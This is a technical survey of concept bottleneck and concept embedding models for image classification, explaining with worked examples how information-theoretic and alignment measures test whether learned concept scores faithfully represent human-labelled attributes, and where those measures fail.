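# Mutual information and alignment measures for concept-based neural networks

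## Concept bottleneck models and the information measures applied to them

A concept-based neural network makes its prediction in two steps. It first estimates a list of properties that people have names for from a raw input such as a photograph, then uses that list to compute the answer to the task. For example, a bird classifier might output that a red wing is present and a hooked beak is absent before it predicts the species, so a user can check and correct these intermediate values. The values may not mean what their names suggest, and researchers have used statistics and information theory to test whether they do.

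The standard design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes how to convert an ordinary network into a CBM by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty for disagreement between those units and human annotations. Earlier systems for recognising faces and animals also predicted named attributes first, but end-to-end networks, which predict the answer directly from pixels, soon beat them on accuracy.

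### Bird species from named attributes

One of the two tasks Koh and colleagues studied uses CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers with no special knowledge of birds marked each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Each mark came from a single worker, and the marks are noisy. For example, workers may disagree about whether a belly is red or rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were marked as having black wings, they labelled every crow "black wing". They then kept only the attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote, which cut 312 to 112. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) explains that wing colour, which has many possible values, becomes a set of binary concepts such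 as "has_wing_color_red" and "has_wing_color_brown".

Because of the vote, a concept label in CUB (the human annotation, written c) describes the species, not the individual photograph. A photograph of a brown female is labelled "red wing: present" if most photographs of her species show red wings. Koh and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions, which arise from differences in sex and age and from body parts hidden in the picture. Their other dataset, of 36,369 knee x-rays, has separate labels for each image, so two knees with the same arthritis grade can have different labels for bone spurs.

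A CBM composes two functions. The concept encoder g maps the photograph x to concept scores ĉ = g(x), one for each of the 112 concepts. For CUB, the encoder is Inception-v3, an existing image-recognition network. The task head f maps the scores to ŷ = f(ĉ), a prediction of the species y. Here the head is a single linear layer that computes a weighted sum of the 112 scores for each species, and the predicted species is the one with the highest sum. The head has no other input, so the photograph can affect the prediction only through those 112 scores.

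This arrangement allows interventions, in which a person replaces a concept score, usually with the true label, and the head recomputes the prediction. Suppose the model scores a black bird with a black beak as medium-sized and predicts a crow. Changing the size to large, with everything else fixed, may change the prediction to a raven. On CUB, Koh and colleagues intervene on related concepts together, because a person who can see the wing can label every wing-colour concept at once. An intervention shows how the model's prediction depends on a concept, not whether the concept causes the outcome. For example, correcting a model's swelling score can improve its arthritis prediction even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis.

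### Independent, sequential and joint training

Training requires examples that include x, c and y. It uses two loss functions, L_c, which penalises concept scores that differ from their labels, and L_y, which penalises wrong task predictions. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining these losses.

In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concept labels from photographs, while the head learns to predict species from the true labels. The two parts meet only at test time, when the head receives the encoder's imperfect scores in place of the clean labels it learned from. Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way, and then fits the head to the encoder's outputs, so the head can adjust to the encoder's usual errors. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

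L_y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_c(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

where j runs over the concepts. The weight λ sets the price of a concept error relative to a task error. As λ approaches 0 the concept labels stop mattering and the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network; as λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. For CUB Koh and colleagues settled on λ = 0.01. That looks negligible, but it multiplies each of 112 terms, so the concepts together weigh about as much as the task.

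On held-out photographs, the independent model got 24.0% of species wrong, the sequential model 24.3% and the joint model 19.9%, against 17.5% for a standard network. All three CBMs got roughly 3% of concepts wrong. The joint model may have done better on species because its concept scores track features such as wings and beaks slightly better, or because the task loss pushed extra information about species into those scores, which is leakage. Its concept error of 3.1% instead of 3.4% does not rule out leakage.

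### Hard, soft and logit scores

The encoder's raw output for a concept is a logit ℓ, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), maps the logit to a soft score between 0 and 1. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues describe a soft score as the model's confidence that the concept is present (*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, 2021). Thresholding the soft score at 0.5 gives a hard score of 0 or 1.

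If two photographs have logits of 0.2 and 3 for "red wing", their soft scores are 0.55 and 0.95, but both hard scores are 1. Thresholding therefore removes the difference between a doubtful red wing and an obvious one. The sigmoid maps each logit to a different soft score, so logits and soft scores carry the same information. The choice between them can still affect training. When Koh and colleagues connected the head of a joint CUB model to soft scores instead of logits, its species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspected that the squashing made optimisation harder.

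Logits also make interventions awkward, because a label of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues instead use the 95th percentile of that concept's training logits when the label is 1, and the 5th percentile when it is 0. The size of an intervention's effect therefore depends partly on the choice of percentiles.

Model names in this literature can indicate both the type of score and the type of training. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) use "hard CBM" for an independently trained model with binary scores, and "soft CBM" and "logit CBM" for jointly trained ones. A comparison between a hard and a soft CBM in that sense therefore varies both the score type and the training type.

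### Concept embedding models

A single number per concept is a narrow passage, and Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, widened it. Their concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors from the input for each concept i: ĉᵢ⁺, meant to represent the concept as present, and ĉᵢ⁻, meant to represent it as absent. A small scoring function reads both and outputs a probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present. The head then receives the mixture

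ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ · ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) · ĉᵢ⁻

Suppose the vectors have two entries, with ĉ⁺ = (2, 1) and ĉ⁻ = (0, −1), and the model assigns "red wing" a probability of 0.1. The mixture is then (0.2, −0.8). If a user sees that the wing is red and sets the probability to 1, the head receives (2, 1) instead. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prepare the head for such replacements by making them at random during training, a procedure they named RandInt.

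When a person corrects a soft score to 1 in a CBM, the head receives the same number regardless of the photograph. In a CEM, the corrected vector ĉ⁺ still varies between photographs because the network computes it from the input. The head can therefore receive different "red wing" vectors for two birds even after a person has confirmed that both have red wings.

### When the concept list is incomplete

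A concept set is complete if it determines the task label as well as the input does. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) treat the 112 CUB concepts as complete because the concept labels predict the species perfectly, and they create an incomplete version by keeping only 22. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that concept sets are normally incomplete outside benchmarks, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need.

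The usual remedy is a residual channel, a path that carries information to the head outside the named concepts. The prediction becomes ŷ = f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is a representation of the input without concept labels. Koh and colleagues raised the idea in 2020 and noted its drawback, which is that the extra path may carry the same concept a user is trying to correct. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) groups the many current forms of this design under the name "concept sidechannel models".

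The simplest form adds unlabelled units to the bottleneck, as Mahinpei and colleagues did with one extra unit for a missing concept. Another adds the output of a second, unconstrained predictor to the concept-based prediction. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses an optional channel and switches it off at random during training to encourage reliance on the concepts. Intervening on a concept leaves the channel's contents unchanged. Marcou and colleagues instead model the concepts and the residual variables (20 by default) as jointly Gaussian, so correcting a concept also shifts any residual variable correlated with it.

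Language models can have the same structure. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the vector that produces the next word is the sum of a part from known concepts, a part from unknown concepts and a remainder. Removing the remainder lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, from about 0.36 to 0.31, and the developers kept the remainder. Keeping it makes the model harder to interpret, because a residual channel can change how much a named concept appears to matter.

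### Entropy, mutual information and correlation

The measures are easiest to follow in an example small enough to compute by hand. Suppose two concepts, c1 ("red wing") and c2 ("red belly"), are independent and each present in half of all birds. One task is to predict whether a bird has at least one of them (OR), and the other is to predict whether it has exactly one (XOR).

| c1 | c2 | Probability | y = c1 OR c2 | y = c1 XOR c2 |
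|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

Entropy measures uncertainty. Timme, Alford and colleagues (2011), in *Multivariate information measures*, give the formula as H(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does c1. Under OR, y equals 1 three times in four, so

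H(y) = 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits

The answer is a little easier to guess than a coin flip.

Mutual information is the reduction in that uncertainty from learning another variable: I(c1; y) = H(y) − H(y | c1), where H(y | c1) is the average entropy of y that remains once c1 is known. If the wing is red, y is 1 and no uncertainty remains. If it is not, y depends only on the belly, and one bit remains. The average is 0.5 bits, so I(c1; y) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. Mutual information is symmetric in its two variables, and it is zero only if they are independent.

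Conditional mutual information is how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another when a third is already known. When the wing is known, the belly removes all the remaining uncertainty about y: I(c2; y | c1) = H(y | c1) − H(y | c1, c2) = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bits. On its own, the belly provides only 0.311 bits. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) applies the same formula to a trained model, with the concept scores as the new information and the concept labels as already known.

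Espinosa Zarlenga expresses completeness as I(y; x | c) ≈ 0, meaning that the input x adds almost no information about the task label y once the concept labels c are known. In the OR task, c1 and c2 together are complete, but c1 alone is not, because a photograph that shows the belly still adds 0.5 bits about y.

An older definition of completeness, from *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019), uses accuracy. It takes the best accuracy attainable from the concepts, subtracts the accuracy of random guessing, and divides the result by the full model's accuracy minus that of random guessing. For c1 alone, the best attainable accuracy is 0.75, so with a perfect model and a coin-flip baseline the score is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Always answering "yes" is also right 75% of the time, so the score is 0 against that baseline.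 Unlike accuracy, mutual information also counts information that changes the probabilities of the answers without changing the best guess.

Pearson correlation, r, is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1. For c1 and y under OR, the covariance is 1/2 − (1/2)(3/4) = 0.125 and the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.433, so r = 0.577. Unlike mutual information, correlation can be negative. A "red wing" score that is always the opposite of its label has a correlation of −1 with that label and the full 1 bit of mutual information.

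For two binary variables, r is zero exactly when they are independent, but this does not hold for soft scores. Let a score take the values 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 equally often, and let y be 1 only when the score is 0.5. The correlation is zero because high and low scores cancel, yet the score determines y completely, and their mutual information is 0.918 bits. Mahinpei and colleagues raised this objection to a training method that decorrelates concept representations, since removing correlation need not remove shared information.

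### Concepts that are informative only together

In the XOR column, y is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its entropy is 1 bit. Learning that the wing is red doesn't change these odds, since y is then 1 if the belly is not red and 0 if it is. So c1 has zero mutual information, I(c1; y), and zero correlation with y, and the same holds for c2. Together the two concepts determine y, so their joint mutual information with it is the full 1 bit. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) presents XOR as the canonical example of synergy, information that exists only in the combination. A test that compared each concept with the task separately would discard both. Yeh and colleagues extend the example to any number of fair, independent concepts. When the task is the XOR of all of them, leaving out any one drops the completeness score from 1 to 0.

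OR falls in between. The separate contributions add up to 0.623 bits, 0.189 short of the total, and theorists disagree about how to divide that total. They usually discuss the AND function, which has the same values because it is OR with the 0s and 1s swapped. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) assigns 0.311 bits to each input alone and 0.189 bits to synergy, on the premise that independent inputs cannot be redundant. Timme and colleagues use a different decomposition and count 0.311 bits as redundant, 0.5 as synergy and none as belonging to either input alone. The mutual informations are the same in both accounts, so how many bits a concept "contributes" depends on the decomposition chosen.

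### What a concept score ought to carry

If "red wing" is present in exactly ten of the 200 CUB species, the fewest that Koh and colleagues' filter allows, and the photographs are spread evenly across species, the label has an entropy of 0.286 bits and the species has log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits. A hard score can hold at most 1 bit. A soft score could take a different value for every species, above 0.5 for the ten with red wings and below 0.5 for the other 190. It would then have perfect concept accuracy and also identify the species.

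*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes the problem to the training objective. The objective rewards a representation ĉ for being sufficient, meaning that the concept label c can be recovered from it, or I(ĉ; c) = H(c). It does not require the representation to be minimal, meaning that ĉ contains no information about the input x beyond the label, or I(ĉ; x | c) = 0. For a score labelled "red wing", the measures therefore have to show whether it contains any or all of the information about red wings, and whether it contains anything else.

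## Agreement between a learned concept and its human label

The simplest test of a concept score is to compare it with the concept label on photographs the network has not seen. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2026) reports that developers still judge most concept bottleneck models (CBMs) by concept accuracy and task accuracy alone. Concept accuracy is easy to compute, but it can be high for reasons that have little to do with the concept.

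### Accuracy, F1 and ROC-AUC

Concept accuracy is the share of hard scores that equal their labels. If "red wing" is present in ten of 200 equally common species, a network that always outputs "absent" is 95% accurate.

The F1 score avoids this by ignoring correct "absent" answers. Its formula is 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the correct "present" answers, FP the wrong "present" answers and FN the wrong "absent" answers. ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses the soft scores instead. It is the probability that a random photograph with the concept has a higher score than a random one without it, counting ties as half. The table gives all three measures for 1,000 photographs, 50 of which show red wings.

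| Network's output | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for every photograph | 95% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 for red wings, 0.1 for all others | 95% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 for 40 of the red-winged birds and for 40 others, 0 for the rest | 95% | 0.62 | 0.88 |

Accuracy is the same for all three networks. F1, like accuracy, depends on the threshold, and lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would raise the second network's F1 from 0 to 1. AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so the second network has an AUC of 1 even though its hard scores would never report a red wing to a user. None of these measures captures what else a score contains, so even a soft "red wing" score that also identifies the species can be perfect on all three.

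Concept accuracy and AUC can rank the same models in opposite orders. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained a joint CBM, a CEM and a constrained model that computes each concept score from one small patch of the image. All three used CUB's original labels, which describe individual photographs. Concept accuracy was 80.2% for the joint CBM, 79.8% for the CEM and 74.8% for the constrained model. Their AUCs were 64.0%, 66.6% and 70.2%, respectively.

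Measured agreement also depends on the choice of labels. The species-level labels used in most CUB studies match the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, or 84% when counting only the labels annotators were most certain of. A network that recognised the species and looked up its attributes would be 100% accurate on the species-level labels without checking the photograph for each attribute. The joint CBM reached 94.8% on these labels. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can get well above 82% only by predicting attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. However, some of the disagreement is annotator error, so a careful observer of each photograph might also do somewhat better than 82%.

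### Matching units that have no names

All of these measures require knowing which score belongs to which label. When a network learns concepts without concept labels, its units have to be matched to human concepts afterwards. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) compute the Pearson correlation between every label and every learned concept on the test data, then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. They reorder the concepts accordingly and compute accuracy and F1 as usual.

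A small made-up matrix shows why the matching has to consider all the pairs at once.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "red wing" | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| "red belly" | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Matching the largest entry first pairs "red wing" with unit 1 and leaves "red belly" with unit 2, for a total of 0.9. The best permutation pairs "red wing" with unit 2 and "red belly" with unit 1, for a total of 1.3.

Bortolotti and colleagues applied the method to pairs of handwritten digits. When the task was to predict the sum, a CBM trained without concept labels reached an F1 of 0.98 on the task and 0.99 on the digits. When the task was only to predict whether the sum was odd, its F1 was 0.90 on the task and 0.09 on the digits. The second task requires only the parity of each digit, so the network can merge the digits into a few groups and still answer correctly.

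This matters when the test data differ from the training data. In another version of the parity task, no training pair had an even digit followed by an odd one. A network can fit such data by subtracting the second digit's parity from the first digit's, which fails only on the missing pairs. The CBM's task F1 was 0.99 on the kinds of pairs it had seen and 0.01 on the missing kind. Labels for every digit raised the F1 on missing pairs to 0.40, and adding supervision of the rule that connects digits to answers raised it to 0.97, so correct concepts did not guarantee that the head used them correctly.

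Matching units to labels by the highest total correlation would avoid pairing a label with a unit that always outputs its opposite. Yet such a unit can be acceptable under Bortolotti and colleagues' definition, in which a model has the "intended semantics" if its concepts equal the true ones up to reordering and invertible changes such as negation, provided that the head undoes those changes. Absolute correlation or mutual information would find that match. Choosing the permutation on the same data used for the final score can also inflate the score, although the effect should be small with ten digits and 6,000 test examples.

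### Aligning axes by concept whitening

Concept whitening builds a correspondence between concept and label into the network, instead of looking for one after training as matching does. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) replace one normalisation layer of an image classifier with a two-stage module.

The first stage subtracts the mean μ of the layer's outputs from each output vector z and multiplies the result by a matrix W that satisfies WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the outputs. The new coordinates, W(z − μ), are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. Rotation preserves both properties, so the second stage can rotate the coordinates to align with the concepts. Using a set of example images for each concept, the second stage looks for perpendicular axes such that the images of concept j have the highest possible average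 value on axis j, summed over all concepts. Training alternates between the classification task and this rotation, which is updated every 20 batches.

Decorrelation is needed because ordinary networks represent different concepts with vectors that point in similar directions. Chen and colleagues measured this as the average cosine similarity between images of two different concepts, divided by the average for images of the same concept. For seven kinds of object, this ratio averaged 0.94 in a standard network and 0.35 after concept whitening. In separate tests on scene recognition, the whitened models' accuracy stayed within 1% of that of the original models.

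An axis named after a concept may represent something simpler. When the module was in the network's second layer, the images that scored highest on the "airplane" axis generally showed a white or grey object on a blue background. The top images shared the concept's meaning only when the module was in a much later layer. The rotation finds the best direction available in a layer, and early layers have no good direction for airplanes.

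Uncorrelated axes cannot perfectly match correlated labels, and labels such as "red wing" and "red belly" may well be correlated. If two labels have correlation ρ, the average correlation between two uncorrelated axes and their respective labels is at most (√(1 + ρ) + √(1 − ρ))/2. For ρ = 0.6, this limit is 0.95, even if the network has learned both concepts perfectly. Whitening makes axes uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, so they can still share information.

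### The concept alignment score

A CEM passes a vector to the head for each concept, and a vector has no accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore proposed the concept alignment score, which tests whether inputs with similar representations also have the same concept label. The computation has four steps:

1. For one concept, collect its representations for all N test inputs.
2. Group them into ρ clusters with k-medoids, an algorithm that builds each cluster around one of the data points.
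3. Compute the homogeneity of the clusters, h = 1 − H(C | cluster)/H(C), where C is the concept label.
4. Repeat for different numbers of clusters and for every concept, and average the results.

The number of clusters runs from 2 to N, in steps of 50 to save time. For CBMs with hard or soft scores, the clustering uses the logits.

Homogeneity is mutual information on a different scale. Since I(C; cluster) = H(C) − H(C | cluster), dividing by H(C) gives

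h = I(C; cluster)/H(C)

This is the fraction of the label's entropy that knowing the cluster removes. It is 1 if every cluster contains only one label value and 0 if the clusters are independent of the label.

Suppose there are eight photographs, five with red wings and three without, and the algorithm forms two clusters of four. Cluster A contains four birds with red wings. Cluster B contains one with red wings and three without. The entropy of the label is

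H(C) = (5/8) × 0.678 + (3/8) × 1.415 = 0.954 bits

Cluster A has an entropy of 0. In cluster B the proportions are 1/4 and 3/4, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. Each cluster contains half the photographs, so H(C | cluster) = 0.406 bits and

h = 1 − 0.406/0.954 = 0.575

Giving each cluster its majority label would correctly label seven of the eight birds, an accuracy of 87.5%. Homogeneity is lower because it measures the remaining uncertainty relative to the label's entropy. The formula for H(C) in the appendix to the CEM paper divides the counts by 2 instead of by N, which would give a negative entropy in this example. Implementations should use the standard entropies, as here.

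A more serious problem is that averaging over cluster counts inflates the score. When there are as many clusters as inputs, each cluster contains one input and h is 1 for any representation. Suppose a concept is present in half of a large test set and the representation contains no information about it. Clusters of two inputs will then have matching labels half the time by chance, so h is about 0.5. If the clusters are always nearly equal in size, averaging h over every count from 2 to N gives about 0.49. A score of 0.5 on such a concept is therefore close to the worst possible result.

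Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used the score in 2022 to argue that vectors represent concepts at least as faithfully as single numbers do. Their scores for three of the datasets appear below, in percent. Dot is a synthetic task about the directions of vectors, and CelebA consists of photographs of faces.

| Model | Dot | CUB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concept labels | 57.3 | 82.1 | 71.7 |
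| CBM with hard scores | 93.4 | 81.2 | 74.5 |
| CBM with soft scores | 87.9 | 80.8 | 75.6 |
| CBM with added unlabelled units | 72.7 | 83.2 | 77.5 |
| CEM | 96.0 | 86.1 | 79.5 |

The CEM has the highest score in each column. But on CUB, a network trained without concept labels scored slightly higher than the two ordinary CBMs, although the confidence intervals overlap. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that this is because many CUB concepts are present only in particular species. A network trained to separate species produces single-species clusters, which are homogeneous for any concept that depends on the species, so it can score high on CUB by learning the task alone.

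### Extra information does not lower the score

A representation can have a homogeneity of 1 even if it contains far more than its concept. Suppose the "red wing" representation has two entries. The first is 1,000 if the wing is red and 0 if not, and the second is the species number, from 1 to 200. With two clusters, the algorithm separates red wings from other wings. With more clusters, it only divides birds that share a label, so homogeneity stays at 1 even though the second entry identifies the species.

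CEMs show a milder form of this pattern. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the vectors for "has white wings", they found one large group for birds with the concept and another for birds without it. Within each group, birds of the same species formed smaller groups. They took this as a sign of rich semantics. The smaller groups also mean the vectors contain information about the species beyond the concept label, which the alignment score does not penalise.

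The score is better at detecting missing information, but a low score doesn't prove that any is missing. Suppose the first entry is 1 or 0 instead of 1,000 or 0, and the ten red-winged species are spread evenly through the numbering. Splitting the birds into two clusters now separates species 1 to 100 from species 101 to 200. Each cluster contains five red-winged species, so homogeneity is 0. The first entry still encodes the concept in full, but the differences in species number are so much larger that they determine the clusters. This may be why the CBM with unlabelled units scored only 72.7 on Dot, even though its concept accuracy was similar to the other models'. For that model, the clustering combines each concept's own score with all the unlabelled units.

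Comparing predictions made from a concept score with predictions made from its label can reveal information in the score beyond the label. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* reports such a test on knee x-rays, using CBMs with one concept each. When the models predicted the arthritis grade from the concept's true value, the root mean square error was between 0.59 and 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. Joint CBMs, which used their learned scores, had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50. An improvement this large means that the scores contained information beyond the concept. Independently trained CBMs had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, close to those from the true values.

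### Accurate concepts from the wrong part of the image

A score can also match its label while depending on the wrong evidence. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* examines this with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence an output. It applies three saliency methods to CUB training photographs for which both a joint and an independent CBM had predicted the concept correctly. The marked region covered the whole bird for "wing pattern", and none of the methods marked the leg for "leg colour". Independent training did not help, although it had largely removed the extra information in the x-ray test.

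The evidence consists of a few example images, and the researchers suspected that existing saliency methods might not suit concept bottlenecks. In later work, Saralajew and colleagues avoided these methods by blurring the body part that a concept refers to. A CEM's concept score fell by only 0.034 on a scale of 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random region. They attribute the problem partly to species-level labels. A bird's head is often enough to identify its species, and the species determines every label, including those for wings and tails.

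### Other quantities called concept alignment

"Concept alignment" can also refer to quantities that do not involve concept labels. *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the average cosine similarity between the concept scores of inputs from the same class. Its model, which combines concepts through logic gates, scored 0.928 on CUB, compared with 0.862 for an ordinary CBM. Concept scores that are consistent within a class raise this measure even if they are wrong, so a network that gave every crow the same wrong list of attributes would score 1 for crows.

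*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses alignment to describe how well a neuron matches a written description. The method collects the image regions that activate the neuron most and converts them to vectors with a model such as CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space. It averages these vectors, computes the cosine similarity between the average and each description on a list, and subtracts the average's similarity to an empty description. The neuron's alignment is the highest result. The method uses separate lists for valid concepts, such as "curved horns" for an ox, and spurious ones, such as "palm tree". The result depends on how well CLIP represents the concept. It also reflects only what the neuron responds to most strongly, so it doesn't measure how often the neuron correctly indicates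 the concept.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses "alignment constraint" in a different sense, to mean a limit on the task head's weights, such as a rule that a concept may only count in favour of an answer. One such rule reduced the weight of a poorly detected concept to zero. Correcting every concept by hand then improved accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 points without the rule, because the head no longer used the concept that most often needed correction.

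## Whether each learned concept carries one human concept

A "red wing" score that matches its label on every photograph may still contain information about whether the belly is red. One way to test for this is to measure how well each score predicts the labels of the other concepts.

A score for one concept can predict another concept without being impure, because the labels themselves can be correlated. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of baldness and beards, which tend to occur in the same people. *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) points out that the labels in CUB are also highly correlated. Suppose "red wing" and "red belly" are each present in half of all birds, and the two labels agree for 80% of birds. The "red wing" label then predicts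 the "red belly" label with 80% accuracy. A perfect "red wing" score would do the same, so a "red wing" score is impure only if it predicts "red belly" better than the "red wing" label does.

### Disentanglement scores

Older measures come from disentanglement learning, which trains networks to separate the independent factors behind their data, such as the shape, size and position of a figure in a computer-generated image.

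For each label, the mutual information gap (MIG) takes the highest mutual information between the label and any learned score, subtracts the second-highest, and divides by the label's entropy to give a value from 0 to 1. MIG is the average of these values over all labels. SAP computes a similar gap from how well each score predicts the label, often with a linear model. DCI disentanglement uses the importance of each score for predicting each label, and is high when nearly all of a score's importance is for a single label.

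Correlated labels lower the MIG of a perfect model. In the example above, the "red wing" label has 1 bit of mutual information with the "red wing" score and 0.28 bits with the "red belly" score, so the gap is 0.72. The gap would be 1 only if the "red belly" score were independent of the "red wing" label, which would make the score wrong about many bellies.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had three other objections. These measures assume one number per concept, which excludes vectors. Some require a known process for generating the data, which photographs lack. They can also miss information hidden in small variations of a soft score.

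### The oracle impurity score

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead use the true labels as the standard of comparison. Their oracle impurity score (OIS) has four steps for a model with k concepts:

1. For each pair of concepts i and j, train a small helper network to predict label j from representation i, using 80% of the test data.
2. Compute each helper's AUC on the remaining 20%. These values form the k × k purity matrix, π(ĉ, c).
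3. Do the same with the true labels in place of the representations, which gives the oracle matrix, π(c, c).
4. Subtract the second matrix from the first and compute

OIS = (2/k) · ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖_F

The Frobenius norm, ‖·‖_F, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An AUC normally lies between 0.5 and 1, so no entry of the difference exceeds 0.5 in size and the OIS lies between 0 and 1. The upper limit of 1 is not strict, because a helper can do worse than chance on new data and have an AUC below 0.5. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports some oracle entries below 0.5.

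For the two bird concepts, the oracle matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. The table shows the OIS of four possible models, assuming ideal helpers. Each pair lists the AUC for predicting the wing label, then the AUC for predicting the belly label.

| Model | AUCs from "red wing" score | AUCs from "red belly" score | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores equal their labels | 1, 0.8 | 0.8, 1 | 0 |
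| "Red wing" score also encodes the belly | 1, 1 | 0.8, 1 | 0.20 |
| Each score is wrong at random for 10% of birds | 0.9, 0.74 | 0.74, 0.9 | 0.16 |
| The two scores are swapped | 0.8, 1 | 1, 0.8 | 0.40 |

In the second row, only one entry differs from the oracle matrix, by 0.2, so the OIS is (2/2) × 0.2 = 0.2. The third model has no hidden information, but its OIS is almost as high because the score counts missing information as well as extra information, and random errors remove some of both kinds of predictability.

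*Certified, Not Explained* (Parveen and Zia, 2026) therefore splits the OIS into an own-concept part, from the diagonal, and an excess cross-concept part. The paper applies this split score to a CBM that predicts whether lung nodules are malignant from six properties that radiologists rate. In an earlier version of the model, giving each concept its own group of channels slightly reduced leakage, which showed up in the split score but not in the OIS. In the final model, the cross-concept part matched the level expected from correlations among the true concepts.

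The OIS also depends on the number of concepts, k. If the labels are independent and every score is constant, the diagonal entries are all off by 0.5 and the others are correct, so the OIS is 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two concepts and 0.09 for 112. A model can therefore have a low OIS on a long list of concepts without having learned any of them.

Because OIS uses the labels as its standard, it can miss impurity when the labels are strongly correlated. If two labels agree for 99% of birds, swapping their concepts' scores gives an OIS of only 0.02. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* notes that OIS is low whenever the representations reproduce the correlations in the dataset. A model with a low OIS may therefore have learned those correlations instead of the concepts.

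Published values are not always comparable. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* uses the same name for a formula that replaces the AUCs with DCI's importances and sums the squared differences without taking the square root.

### The niche impurity score

Several representations together can reveal a concept that none of them reveals alone, as in the XOR example. The OIS would miss this because it is computed from one representation at a time. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the niche impurity score (NIS) for such cases.

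For each label, the niche is the set of representations whose absolute Pearson correlation with the label exceeds a threshold β. If a representation is a vector, the largest absolute correlation among its entries is used. A small network then predicts the label from the representations outside the niche. The niche impurity score (NIS) is the network's AUC, averaged over all labels and over values of β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. A score of 0.5 means that the representations outside the niches contain no information about the labels, and 1 means that these representations determine the labels.

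The NIS does not subtract an oracle value, so correlated labels raise it even for a perfect model. In the bird example, the correlation between the labels is 0.6. When β is below 0.6, both scores are in the niche and the AUC is 0.5. When β is above 0.6, the "red belly" score falls outside the niche of "red wing" and predicts "red wing" with an AUC of 0.8. The average over β is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62.

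Ordinary errors also raise the NIS. Suppose the labels are independent and each score is wrong at random for 10% of birds. Each score then has a correlation of 0.8 with its own label, so it falls outside its own niche when β is above 0.8. The network can then use the score to predict that label with an AUC of 0.9, which makes the NIS 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58.

### Tests on artificial and trained representations

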